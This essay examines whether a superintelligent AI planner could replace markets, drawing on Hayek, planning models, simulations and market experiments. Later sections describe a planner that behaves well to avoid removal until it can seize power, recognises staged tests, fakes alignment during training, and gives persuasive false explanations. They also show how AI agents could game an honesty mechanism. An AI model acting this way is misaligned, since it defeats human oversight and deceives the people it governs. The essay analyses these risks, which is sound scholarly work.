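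A defender could cite Hale, who thought that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would neither increase nor reduce the constraint people live under. If property owners already coerce everyone else, replacing them with a planner might seem to change only who does the coercing. But Hale also explained that owners can't dictate whatever terms they like, because workers can leave for another employer and customers can keep their money. A single planner would remove the first check, and rationing would remove the second.

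## Could one planner hold the knowledge that markets use?

Step 4 of the argument from markets assumes that a superintelligent planner could coordinate people's work at least as well as a market does. Hayek's followers usually answer that no planner could know enough, but this objection combines three separate obstacles. The planner has to collect the facts, and then it has to compute a good allocation from them. If Hayek was right about competition, some of the facts also don't exist until people compete and trade, so nobody could collect them beforehand. AI has made much more progress against some of these obstacles than against others.

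### Computing an allocation

In 1967 Lange returned to the dispute of the 1930s and thought computers had more or less settled it. He now saw raising and lowering prices until supply met demand as a slow way of solving equations. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay in defence of markets. Soviet planners had similar hopes. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the economy. The plan worried US officials enough that the CIA set up a task force, but the Soviet authorities balked at the cost.

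A standard tool for such planning is linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources when output rises in proportion to inputs. Suppose a planner has 12 tonnes of tin and 90 hours of labour. A batch of cans takes 1 tonne and 10 hours and is worth 40. A batch of solder takes 2 tonnes and 5 hours and is worth 50. If the planner makes only solder, the tin runs out after six batches, worth 300. If it makes only cans, the labour runs out after nine batches, worth 360. The best plan is eight batches of cans and two of solder, which uses up both resources and is worth 420.

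The calculation also produces something like a price. One more tonne of tin would raise the value of the best plan by 20, to 440, so a tonne is worth 20 to the planner, and an hour of labour is worth 2. Mises had objected that a planning office has no common unit for comparing metal with labour, and these figures provide one. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that planners could use such figures as accounting prices, as Fernández Salguero (2026) recounts in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*.

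Computer scientists have long had methods that solve every linear program in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But "size" here includes the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. If the planner records its tin as 12.000413 tonnes instead of 12, the older methods may need more arithmetic steps, although the plan has no more goods or resources. A strongly polynomial algorithm would avoid this. Koh, Natura and colleagues had found one for programs with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column, and described the question of whether one exists for all linear programs as Smale's ninth problem. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial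 algorithm for every linear program on November 24, 2026.

This answers a famous question in mathematics but helps a planner little, because nobody measures quantities of a good like tin to hundreds of digits, and computers could already solve very large linear systems quickly. Fernández Salguero reports that a program balanced the inputs and outputs of 2,600 simulated industries in less than a hundredth of a second.

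Real plans also include all-or-nothing choices, since half a railway does not carry half the freight, and these can be much harder to optimise than linear ones. Even so, Fortnow observes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that people are running out of practical problems that would need a proof that P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) leaves to future work a proof that a policy-maker's allocation problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve every case of it. Such a proof would count against markets too, unless traders can jointly do something that no computer can.

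So computing is the weakest of the obstacles, but the algorithm needs a table of numbers that somebody has to supply. Suppose buyers value a batch of solder at 90, while the planner's table still lists it at 50. The best plan would then be six batches of solder and no cans, worth 540. The planner goes on making eight batches of cans and two of solder, worth 500 at buyers' values. A faster algorithm wouldn't help, because the plan is already the best one for the numbers in the table.

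### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer the most precise account of how AI might help collect the facts. In their model of a firm, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. They ask who should own the cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so how hard a manager tries depends on how much of the benefit she expects to keep.

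Two quantities decide the matter:

- **λ**, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both shops together. It is at least 1.
- **α**, local autonomy, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters if she owned her shop. It lies between 0 and 1.

The parties divide what they earn by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined the business. For a manager, this puts a weight of one half on what she could do alone, one sixth on what she could do with headquarters, and one third on what all three could do together. The last part is the same whoever owns the shops, so we can ignore it.

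Suppose an extra hour of learning is worth 60 when a manager works with headquarters and only her own shop, and α is 0.2. If she owns the shop, she gets 10 (a sixth of 60) plus 6 (half of the 12 she could make alone), for a total of 16. If headquarters owns both shops, she gets 10λ (a sixth of 60λ) and nothing for what she could do alone. She therefore has more reason to learn under central ownership if λ is above 1.6, or in general if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the shops, so above this threshold everyone invests more and the business does better. Headquarters' extra effort could make central ownership better even at a lower λ.

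The model represents Hayek's objection by assuming that a manager cannot transfer her knowledge. Headquarters can own the second café but cannot use it without its manager, so coordination adds nothing when headquarters is working with only one manager. The first manager gets 10 for her extra hour under central ownership and 16 if she owns her shop, and local ownership is always better under this assumption.

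Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this assumption. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its checkout data. AI can also extract know-how from recordings of skilled people at work and find patterns that no person had noticed. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

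Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With N managers and the capacity to process K of their shops, central ownership wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

For ten managers and an α of 0.2, the thresholds are as follows:

| Shops headquarters can process | λ needed for central ownership to win |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Better AI raises K, so central ownership becomes worthwhile with much smaller gains from coordination. With very many managers and enough capacity for all of them, the threshold falls to about 1 + α, or 1.2 in this example. This result may not apply to a whole economy, because the model assumes that headquarters gains the same multiplier from joining two shops as from joining a million.

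A café chain also buys its flour in a market. Its headquarters knows what flour costs because bakers and other chains are bidding for it. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) argues that planning inside an organisation works only when there are outside prices to guide it. A planner in charge of everything would have none. It could compute accounting prices, as in the tin and labour example, but those would be only as good as the values in its table.

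The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite also comes from firms. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers, rather than store managers, chose what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. This fits the model, but mergers and weak competition law could have caused much of the trend, and all these firms still had competitors. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

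Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces that could keep decisions local. People may remain better at rare cases for which there is little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Contracts between machines, like those between people, will leave out some contingencies, so the machine on the spot may need the power to decide. Laws may break up large companies or require a human to make certain decisions, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. AI can also move knowledge outwards, for example by giving an independent café the expertise of a chain's head office. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they think local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent times.

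Others think the problem of collecting this knowledge will not shrink in this way. In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and wrote that productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and privately held, and that a centralized intelligence faces the same difficulty as a central planner. The blogger DBx, who quotes the company, adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. As an example of such knowledge, Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while listening to a business owner ask for more time to repay a loan. A model trained on records of such meetings learns only from what somebody chose to record, which might include the transcript but not the handshake.

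That limits any particular set of records, but the bank could record more. The bank also needs only a machine that makes better loans, even if it doesn't experience the meeting as the manager does. Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars are consistent with his claim, because they learned from examples rather than theory, but they show that a machine can acquire a skill nobody has put into words. Cosmos Institute accepts this about driving but replies that reading people is different in kind, because it depends on years of experience and on having something at stake. It may be different, but the bank example doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn to read people.

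### Facts that only competition brings out

Hayek gave his fullest account of competition in a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure". He pointed out that nobody would hold a race or an examination if they already knew the result. He thought economic competition was likewise worth having because it uncovers facts that nobody would otherwise know or use, such as which goods are worth making and who can make them most cheaply. He accepted that this makes competition hard to test, because measuring how well it had worked in a particular case would require a list of every fact it should have uncovered, and anyone with that list would not need competition.

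The economist Daron Acemoglu made a version of this argument in Project Syndicate in 2023. He thinks Hayek cared as much about how information is created as about how it is used, and quotes Hayek's remark that the relevant knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu infers that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with it. The remark supports this less well than it seems to, because an AI can learn from individual conversations and videos without first turning them into statistics. The point about creating information is harder to answer, and how hard depends on what people mean by discovery.

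People sometimes count noticing an opportunity as part of the knowledge that markets use. The economist Israel Kirzner told a story about a mother who has tried everything to soothe a teething baby. A salesman offers her a colourful toy for five dollars, and it works. She then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made herself for less than a dollar. She already had all the facts but had never thought of using them this way. Kirzner thought successful entrepreneurs are unusually alert to such opportunities. A superintelligence might also be very good at noticing them. AI found the algorithm for linear programming after experts had looked for one for decades, and the discovery did not depend on any new observation of the world.

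Cosmos Institute's example of the Walkman is a harder case for a planner. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because its existence partly created the demand for it. But Morita foresaw that demand after noticing that people took large stereos to the beach. If one executive could foresee demand by watching people, a planner that watched everyone might do so more often.

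The launch settled whether Morita or the surveys were right. Many products fail even though their backers were just as confident, and nobody can be sure which will succeed until customers have had the chance to buy them. A planner could also find out by making a small batch and offering it for sale. The claim that some facts can't be learned without a trial therefore counts only against planners who rely on forecasts alone.

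A single planner would decide which new ideas to try. In a market, an inventor whom ten firms have turned down can try an eleventh or spend her own savings. Under the planner, her idea gets a trial only if the planner thinks it promising or sets aside resources for ideas it expects to fail. A wise planner would set some aside, knowing that its forecasts are sometimes wrong, but it would still have to choose how much and who could use it. Cosmos Institute adds that an entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses her own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system makes a collective bet it cannot reverse.

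Davidson makes a stronger claim. He follows the economist Lynne Kiesling, who argues that some knowledge arises only in the course of a particular exchange and that no mechanism working beforehand and outside the market can reproduce it. Davidson concludes that AI is such a mechanism. He was writing in early 2024, when he could describe all existing AI as built for specific tasks, and this part of his argument is weaker now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop. The model took part in a market, although it made some absurd choices and no profit. An AI that buys and sells can learn from exchange as any other trader does. Kiesling's point is therefore a reason to prefer exchange to advance calculation, whether the traders are people or machines. It still counts against a planner that owns every mine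 and foundry, because such a planner has nobody to buy ore from and so cannot gain the knowledge that arises from buying it.

Another claim is that trading changes what people want. If so, a planner could not learn what people would have wanted in a market by watching people who live under a plan. Cosmos Institute treats this as fatal to planning, but the planner might not need that knowledge, because it could try to satisfy the wants people have under the plan. However, its own decisions would have helped form those wants, so people's reports of satisfaction would be weaker evidence that it served them well than if their wants had formed independently.

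### A planner and a market in simulation

In a June 2026 study, Fernández Salguero runs a planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies, each with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner uses an estimate of demand that is off by about 3% in a typical run. It calculates how much every industry must produce, including the inputs other industries need, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to expected profits, and prices rise or fall with excess demand over ten rounds. The second kind, a "meta-market", smooths prices more strongly and protects more against shortages.

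A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, rights violations and environmental damage. Lower scores are better:

| | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten initial economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every economy and under all 25 weightings the program tried. In a simulated fuel crisis, it failed to meet about 8% of essential demand, compared with 78% for the ordinary market. The program also searched for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, transport failures and other shocks that would make the planner lose to the meta-market, and found none. The result was the same in another hundred economies.

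Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, and his own audit of the program shows why. The program assigns its 140 firms to industries at random, and in the economy he checked, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm. No new firm can enter them, however high prices go. In a real market, someone would probably notice that an industry such as fuel had no sellers. The program leaves out this process of discovery, which Hayek thought made competition worth having, and running it more times does not correct the omission.

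Other rules also favour the planner. The program sets the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner does. The planner has a rule for raising the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand, while the markets have nothing comparable, such as a public reserve. The planner's score can also hide shortages. Suppose households want 100 tonnes of coal and the steelworks need 30. If the planner produces 120 tonnes and the steelworks take their 30, only 90 are left for the households. But the program compares the full 120 with the households' 100 and records no shortage.

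The study's planner averages information from the regions, but the regions decide nothing. The study therefore does not test the polycentric planning named in its title, in which many partly independent bodies make decisions at different levels. Innovation appears only as a source of loss, so no one can invent a product. The study supports the view that computing is not the main obstacle, and it gives other researchers a program they can improve, but it provides no evidence on whether a planner could discover what a market discovers.

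### Planning among other AIs

The simulation also includes an honesty experiment, in which 1,500 participants report their needs and receive goods in proportion to those reports. The planner, which has an independent estimate of each participant's need, penalises exaggeration and adds a further penalty when a report is more than 24% away from that estimate. All the participants overstated their needs at once, by 15% to 140%. The planner caught about 91% of them, and lying left them worse off on average.

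A more careful liar would do better. Suppose one participant with average needs reports 20% too much while everyone else tells the truth, and the planner's estimate of its need is exactly right. Its share rises from 1 to 1.2. The program's formula sets the penalty at 0.42 × 0.2², or about 0.017, and the report stays below the 24% limit, so the participant gains about 0.18 overall. An AI agent acting for a firm could discover this by trying reports of different sizes. The planner could lower the limit, but unless its estimates were perfect, it would then punish more participants who had told the truth, and the agents would start looking for another overstatement that benefits their firms.

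Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that once AI agents act in the economy, a planning AI has to predict how they will behave, including how they predict each other. They conclude that planning an economy is impossible unless nearly everyone lets their AIs share information with the planner. This seems too strong, because the planner might not need to predict every agent exactly. But they are right that better AI makes the economy more complicated as well as increasing how much a planner can process.

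A planner far more capable than everyone else's AI might cope with this. Planning is therefore easiest where ordinary people have only weak AI, which is also where they are least able to resist the planner or check its work.

Acemoglu raises the opposite possibility, that AI will make markets less decentralized. If a few companies supply the models that most people rely on, many apparently separate buyers and sellers may act on the same information and make the same mistakes. The planner would have fewer kinds of agent to understand, and the market would lose some of the variety that made it worth keeping. Acemoglu concludes that Hayek's case for decentralization, which people have usually used to argue against regulation, may now support more of it.

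### What a planner would gain by knowing enough

If a planner overcame all these obstacles, and trials over many years confirmed it, that would support step 4 of the argument from markets. It would also remove the reason for accepting markets that Hayek stressed most, which was human ignorance. If the planner failed, the argument would fail at step 4, whether or not the planner had a will of its own.

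Even if one planner could hold the knowledge that markets use, that would not give it a right to govern, because it might use the knowledge to harm people. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, rather than miscalculating. A well-meaning planner would have used the same knowledge to feed people.

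Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that economic centralization can concentrate political power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms that run the main AI systems can influence what the public reads. If AI makes skills less valuable, people may invest less in education, and education tends to support democratic participation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends more on whether those in charge are accountable than on centralization itself.

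Their model shows what a person gives up even when centralization works. If the café manager owns her shop, she could still earn something after falling out with headquarters. Under central ownership, she would earn nothing. In the model, losing this fallback matters only because it gives her less reason to learn what her customers like, so a large enough gain from coordination can outweigh it. But the fallback also protects her from headquarters, and the model doesn't include the value of that protection.

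## What people can know about a market and about a planner's reasoning

Even if a planner could hold all the knowledge that markets use, the people under it couldn't follow its decisions. Its defenders can answer that nobody can follow the market's workings in detail either. Economists can't trace a particular price back to all its causes, but they know a good deal about why markets work and when they fail. The planner's opacity is like the market's only if people could know something similar about the planner.

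### Explaining the principle

Hayek's essay *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964) deals with events that depend on more facts than anyone can collect. Science can still explain the general pattern of such events, though not the details, and Hayek called this an explanation of the principle. In one of his examples, evolution, no biologist can work out which species will be alive in a million years, but the theory still rules some things out, and Hayek wrote that winged foals would refute it. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* reports that he also put economics, linguistics, geology and the study of how stars form among the sciences of complex phenomena.

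Such explanations can be tested, as Econlib points out. The theory of the tin market predicts that when tin becomes scarcer, its price will rise and the buyers willing to pay least will drop out. If the price regularly fell instead, the theory would be wrong. The theory doesn't predict which firms will drop out, because that depends on the most each firm would pay, which no economist knows.

In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that people can measure only some of the facts that matter in a complex process. He compared the problem to predicting a ball game between players of similar skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can learn all that, but a spectator who knows the rules can still tell what sort of play to expect.

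### Students with numbered cards

In the 1950s the economist Vernon Smith began to test the principle in classrooms. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes how he divided students into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good and gave each a card with a number that nobody else could see. The number was the most a buyer could pay for one unit, or the least a seller could accept. For five to ten minutes the students called out offers, which anyone on the other side could accept. Then they started again with the same cards.

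In the first test, the eleven buyers had limits running from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and the eleven sellers had minimums over the same range. Theory predicts six trades at about $2.00, with a total gain of $7.50. The set-up did not guarantee this result. If each buyer had traded with the seller whose minimum equaled the buyer's limit, all 22 students would have traded and nobody would have gained anything. The average price went from $1.80 in the first round to $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, although the students knew only their own cards and the offers they heard.

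The result depended on the market's rules. In another test, Smith let only sellers call out prices. The predicted price was $2.25, but early buyers paid up to $2.80, saw others pay much less, and refused high offers from then on. The average fell to $2.12 by the third round and stayed there in the fourth. When Smith let buyers call out prices too, the average moved back towards $2.25. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports later experiments in which giving some traders market power also pulled prices consistently away from the prediction, whether or not the traders knew each other's values.

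### Traders that bid at random

Smith's students were trying to get a good price, but Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls finding out almost by accident how little that mattered. Students in his computer trading course at Carnegie Mellon University wanted him to enter a program against theirs, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and what the good was worth to it. The program had no memory and could not learn. Twelve copies trading with each other captured about 99% of the possible gains, nearly the same as human traders, a result that Gode and Sunder spent months checking for a bug.

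*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) concludes that the efficiency of this kind of auction derives "largely from its structure". Gode and Sunder also ran markets in which the programs could trade at a loss. Those markets were less efficient and their prices did not converge, according to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012).

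Sunder's explanation is that the worst mistakes are unlikely and the likely ones lose little value. Suppose one buyer values a tonne of tin at 100 and many others value it at some lower figure. Each bids a random amount no higher than the tin is worth to it, and the highest bid wins. With so many others bidding, at least one of them will almost certainly bid close to that lower figure.

| Value to the others | Chance that one of them wins | Loss if so | Average loss | Average loss if a lottery decides |
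|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Sunder finds that a market's average efficiency is at least 75% if the highest bid wins and bidders have to honour their bids. Without these two rules, the minimum is zero. Sunder also finds that letting sellers quote prices as well raises the minimum from 75% to 81%.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that one of the supposed market rules is a fact about the traders. No exchange can stop a buyer from paying more than a good is worth to her, because it would have to know that value. They also deny that prices in the simulations settled down. In a typical period the standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops the assumption that traders keep drawing new random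 prices, and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient result.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the no-loss rule, and Sunder later described it as the traders' own judgement. So the market's performance comes partly from its rules and partly from a little good sense in each trader. People can know about both, because anyone can read the rules of an exchange and most people have turned down a bad price.

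These experiments cover goods that buyers use rather than resell. Ladley also describes laboratory markets in an asset that pays dividends, where prices often rise well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crash. The principle is therefore a weaker guide to the stock market. Two events there show how well and how badly prices can carry knowledge that nobody can explain.

### The *Challenger* disaster

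The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Rockwell had made the shuttle and its main engines, Martin Marietta the external fuel tank and Morton Thiokol the booster rockets, while Lockheed managed ground support. A presidential commission reported in June that the seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, show that share prices had singled out Thiokol by the end of the first day. The table gives the changes in price, worked out from their figures:

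| | 11:30 to 12:36 | 11:30 to 1:00 | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −6.0% | −7.7% | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | −8.1% | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| Lockheed | −4.8% | −4.8% | −2.1% |
| Rockwell | −1.8% | −4.3% | −2.5% |

At 12:36 anyone judging by prices alone would have blamed Martin Marietta. But the New York Stock Exchange had already given another clue at 11:52 by halting trading in Thiokol and not in the other three contractors. By the close Thiokol had lost about $200 million in market value. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the disaster eventually cost it about the same amount, mostly in lost profit from a later contract it stopped bidding for. Several brokerage analysts had thought the fall was an overreaction.

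Thiokol also depended more on NASA, which provided 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the others. A contributor to the online debate *Crowds and market caps* (2005) accepts that this dependence may explain part of the gap. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that it would account for a fall of only about 4.5%. This is still only one case, and people might not tell the story if the market had picked the wrong company.

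Maloney and Mulherin could not find out how the knowledge reached the price. They found no record of Thiokol insiders selling that day. Together, the people who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided only $113,575 in losses. Someone who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell would have made 0.53% by the close, less than the rise in the Dow Jones index that day.

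So Thiokol's share price may have reflected information that no one could explain, but this was of limited use. Nobody could learn from the price that a seal had stiffened in the cold, or how to redesign it. The price also gave no warning. NASA and Thiokol had known of the problem for at least a year, yet Thiokol's shares were slightly up that morning before the launch. People can be confident that the market was right only because a commission examined the evidence and independently reached the same answer.

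### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The SEC (2010), which regulates the US stock market, and the futures regulator released a preliminary report twelve days later and their full findings on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

The full report traced much of the trouble to a large investor selling 75,000 futures contracts, bets on the level of a share index. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute. The program then sells 900. If high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, start passing the same contracts back and forth, volume might rise to 30,000. The program would then sell 2,700, although no new buyers had arrived. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues,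 in *The Flash Crash*, studied the transaction records and found that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

Nearly five years after the flash crash of May 2010, the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, with manipulating the market and helping to cause the crash (Fortune, 2015). Researchers have disputed whether his orders could have caused it.

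Hayek saw it as a strength of the tin market that buyers did not need to know why tin had become scarce. On 6 May, however, the reason for the fall in share prices mattered, because anyone who took the fall as bad news about American companies and sold made the wrong adjustment. Hussain's complaint that prices hide their causes applies here even to traders who care only about profit.

Yet people could limit the damage without understanding what was causing it. An automatic rule on the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Investigators could later reconstruct much of what happened because thousands of separate firms had left records, and many had no reason to hide anything.

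### One-sided opacity

Gode and Sunder replaced a market's traders with random number generators, and the market lost little of its efficiency. Replacing a planner's reasoning in the same way would leave nothing useful. The planner's reliability depends on that reasoning, so people who can't follow it don't have the kind of knowledge about the planner that Smith's experiments gave them about markets.

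Engineers could offer an explanation of the principle for the planner too. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. This explains how a capable planner could arise, but not what it is trying to do. A planner that wanted people to flourish and one that wanted to stay in charge might score equally well. Traders' deeper aims matter much less in an auction. A buyer who wants tin for toys and one who wants it for bullets both drop out when the price passes their limit.

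The planner's reasoning may also be opaque to everyone except the planner. When the typesetter ends up in a warehouse because of market changes, nobody has the full explanation. A planner that sent him there might know exactly why, and might also know which explanation he would find most persuasive. An honest planner could tell him more than he could learn from any market, but he would have no way to distinguish an honest explanation from a convincing false one.

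In markets, too, some people know things that others don't. Thiokol's engineers knew about the space shuttle's seals when shareholders did not, and the owner of a grain elevator knew what was in the grain mixture. Laws against fraud and insider trading exist largely because people can profit from what others don't know. Someone can therefore accept ignorance that everybody shares and still object when a powerful party knows what others cannot find out.

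A planner might be unable to explain its own reasoning, since solving a problem does not guarantee being able to report how. Nobody would then understand its decisions, which would make it more like the market. But it would still know far more about the typesetter than he knew about it, and people would have even less idea of when it might fail.

### Reading a model's reasoning

People would not have to rely on the planner's own account of its reasons if they could read its internal workings directly. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible. In one way their task is easier than an economist's, because they can copy a model, run it again with one input changed and record every number inside it, whereas nobody can rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with one seller removed. The debate over whether people hold machines to a double standard was partly about this advantage.

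Recording the numbers inside a neural network is much easier than understanding them. On the standard view, many of a network's neurons, the small units that make it up, respond to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons doesn't identify the concepts the model is using. Even someone who knew what each neuron did would be far from knowing what the whole model was planning.

Many models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People can read these steps, but the steps may omit something that affected the answer or include reasons that did not. A tool that translated a model's internal activity directly into words could also produce fluent but wrong translations. Researchers can test such a tool by planting a known aim in a small model and seeing whether the tool finds it. Success would not prove that the tool could find an unplanted aim in a far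 more capable model.

People can sometimes trust a machine without reading its reasoning, because it is too weak to do much harm whatever its goal. That reason would not apply to a superintelligent planner.

### Twenty good years

A long record of governing well may not be enough reason to trust a planner without reading its reasoning. A capable agent with aims of its own might govern well because doing so keeps it in power, and stop once nobody could remove it. A defender might point out that people trusted aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but aspirin can't change its effects in response to being tested.

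Suppose people initially think there is a 60% chance that the planner is sound, a 30% chance that it is incompetent and a 10% chance that it is only waiting for its opportunity. An incompetent planner has a one in five chance of failing visibly in any year. Sound and waiting planners never fail while people can still remove them. After twenty good years, the probabilities are:

| | At the start | After twenty good years |
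|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 85.3% |
| Incompetent | 30% | 0.5% |
| Waiting | 10% | 14.2% |

The record has almost ruled out incompetence, but people should now be slightly more worried that the planner is waiting. This increased worry assumes that a waiting planner never reveals itself. If it had a 5% chance of doing so each year, twenty good years would reduce the probability that it was waiting to about 6%. So a good record is evidence that the planner isn't waiting if people can catch small lapses, but the evidence is weaker the better the planner is at hiding them.

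Staged tests would not fully solve the problem. Suppose engineers set up a situation in which the planner seems able to seize power, and it does nothing. It may have no wish for power, or it may have recognised the test. If a later version fails fewer of these tests, engineers cannot tell from the number of failures alone whether its aims have improved or it has become better at recognising tests.

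Training raises the same doubt. If the planner understood that its makers would alter any aims they disliked, it could behave well in training to keep its aims. Its behaviour would then look the same as that of a planner with good aims.

Human officials can also behave well for years to win trust. But they retire, they depend on colleagues who may report them, and few could seize an entire economy. A market as a whole cannot behave well now in order to exploit people's trust later, though a fraudster within it can. With a planner, people would need evidence beyond its results, such as evidence from tools that read its internal activity. Those tools would have to remain reliable even when the planner knew about them and was more capable than the people who built them.

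## Does it matter that nobody intended the outcome?

Suppose the tools for reading the planner's internal activity worked perfectly and showed no aim behind the decision to send the typesetter to the warehouse. He would still earn 12 a week instead of 30, the same loss as if somebody had chosen it for him. Hayek's defence of the market and step 5 of the argument from markets both rely on the premise that he has less to complain of when nobody chose the loss. Many people find this premise obvious, but even philosophers who agree that domination is a serious wrong disagree about whether it requires an intention.

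### Property as a natural environment

In Pettit's account of freedom, having a master makes a person unfree even if the master is kind, but markets are generally much less of a threat, because only intentional or nearly intentional interference counts. Negligence is nearly intentional, as when a builder throws bricks off a roof without looking. Pure accidents don't count, and neither does competition for scarce goods. When other buyers push the price of tin to 67 and a buyer with a limit of 60 gives up, they have made him worse off but haven't interfered with him in Pettit's sense.

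In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit applied this to the whole system of property. If a property regime arises from countless people adjusting to one another, and nobody dominates anyone along the way, it can resemble a natural environment. The distribution of property may then limit what people can afford much as a mountain range limits where they can travel, without subjecting them to anyone's power. Pettit still considered poverty harmful, because it leaves people fewer choices in which to use their freedom. It can also make a worker so dependent on an employer that the employer dominates him, which is a reason for legal intervention.

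On this view, an allocating machine with no intentions would also be part of the environment in which people act, but the people with control over it would not. Engineers who know of a fault and leave the machine running are negligent, so they interfere with whoever the fault harms. Anyone who can adjust the machine at will dominates everybody whose living depends on it, even if they never adjust it. A machine that did have intentions would itself be a dominator.

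An intended obstacle is worse than an accidental one partly because it can adapt when people try to get around it, and adapting does not require a mind with experiences. So a defender of the planner gets less help than it seems from the doubt, common among philosophers, that a machine can intend anything. If the typesetter loses his trade in a market and later discovers that he can earn more by mending shoes, the market does not respond by blocking him. A planner that needs him in the warehouse can withhold the leather, and if he finds leather elsewhere, it can block that supply too. It blocks these options because they would let him leave. A chess program closes off the escape squares of an opponent's king in the same way, whether or not the program has a mind.

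For this purpose, whether the planner adapts to people's attempts to get round it therefore matters more than whether it has an inner life. A fixed formula that didn't change with people's responses would be more like the flood. A superintelligent planner running a changing economy could hardly work that way.

### A flood, a hose and a levee

Sagar (2019), in *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets*, thinks the comparison between markets and nature fails. He accepts that it makes little sense to resent the natural environment, since resentment is apt for agents, not objects. But he considers several ways a house might flood. If a storm floods it, the owner is unlucky. If a neighbour runs a hose into the basement, the owner has a grievance, though Sagar is unsure whether to call it a loss of freedom, because it looks more like vandalism. If the house floods because the state failed to enforce the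 taxes that would have fixed the levee, opinions differ, and Sagar doubts that one side simply has its facts wrong.

Most market losses resemble the levee case. Sagar points out that competition from a Taiwanese company also involves other agents, because governments, courts and trade bodies have to make and enforce many decisions before it can happen at all. When an industry declines, the harm to its workers also depends on what their government does about it. Hale had similarly traced wages back to property law, but Sagar uses the point specifically against Pettit.

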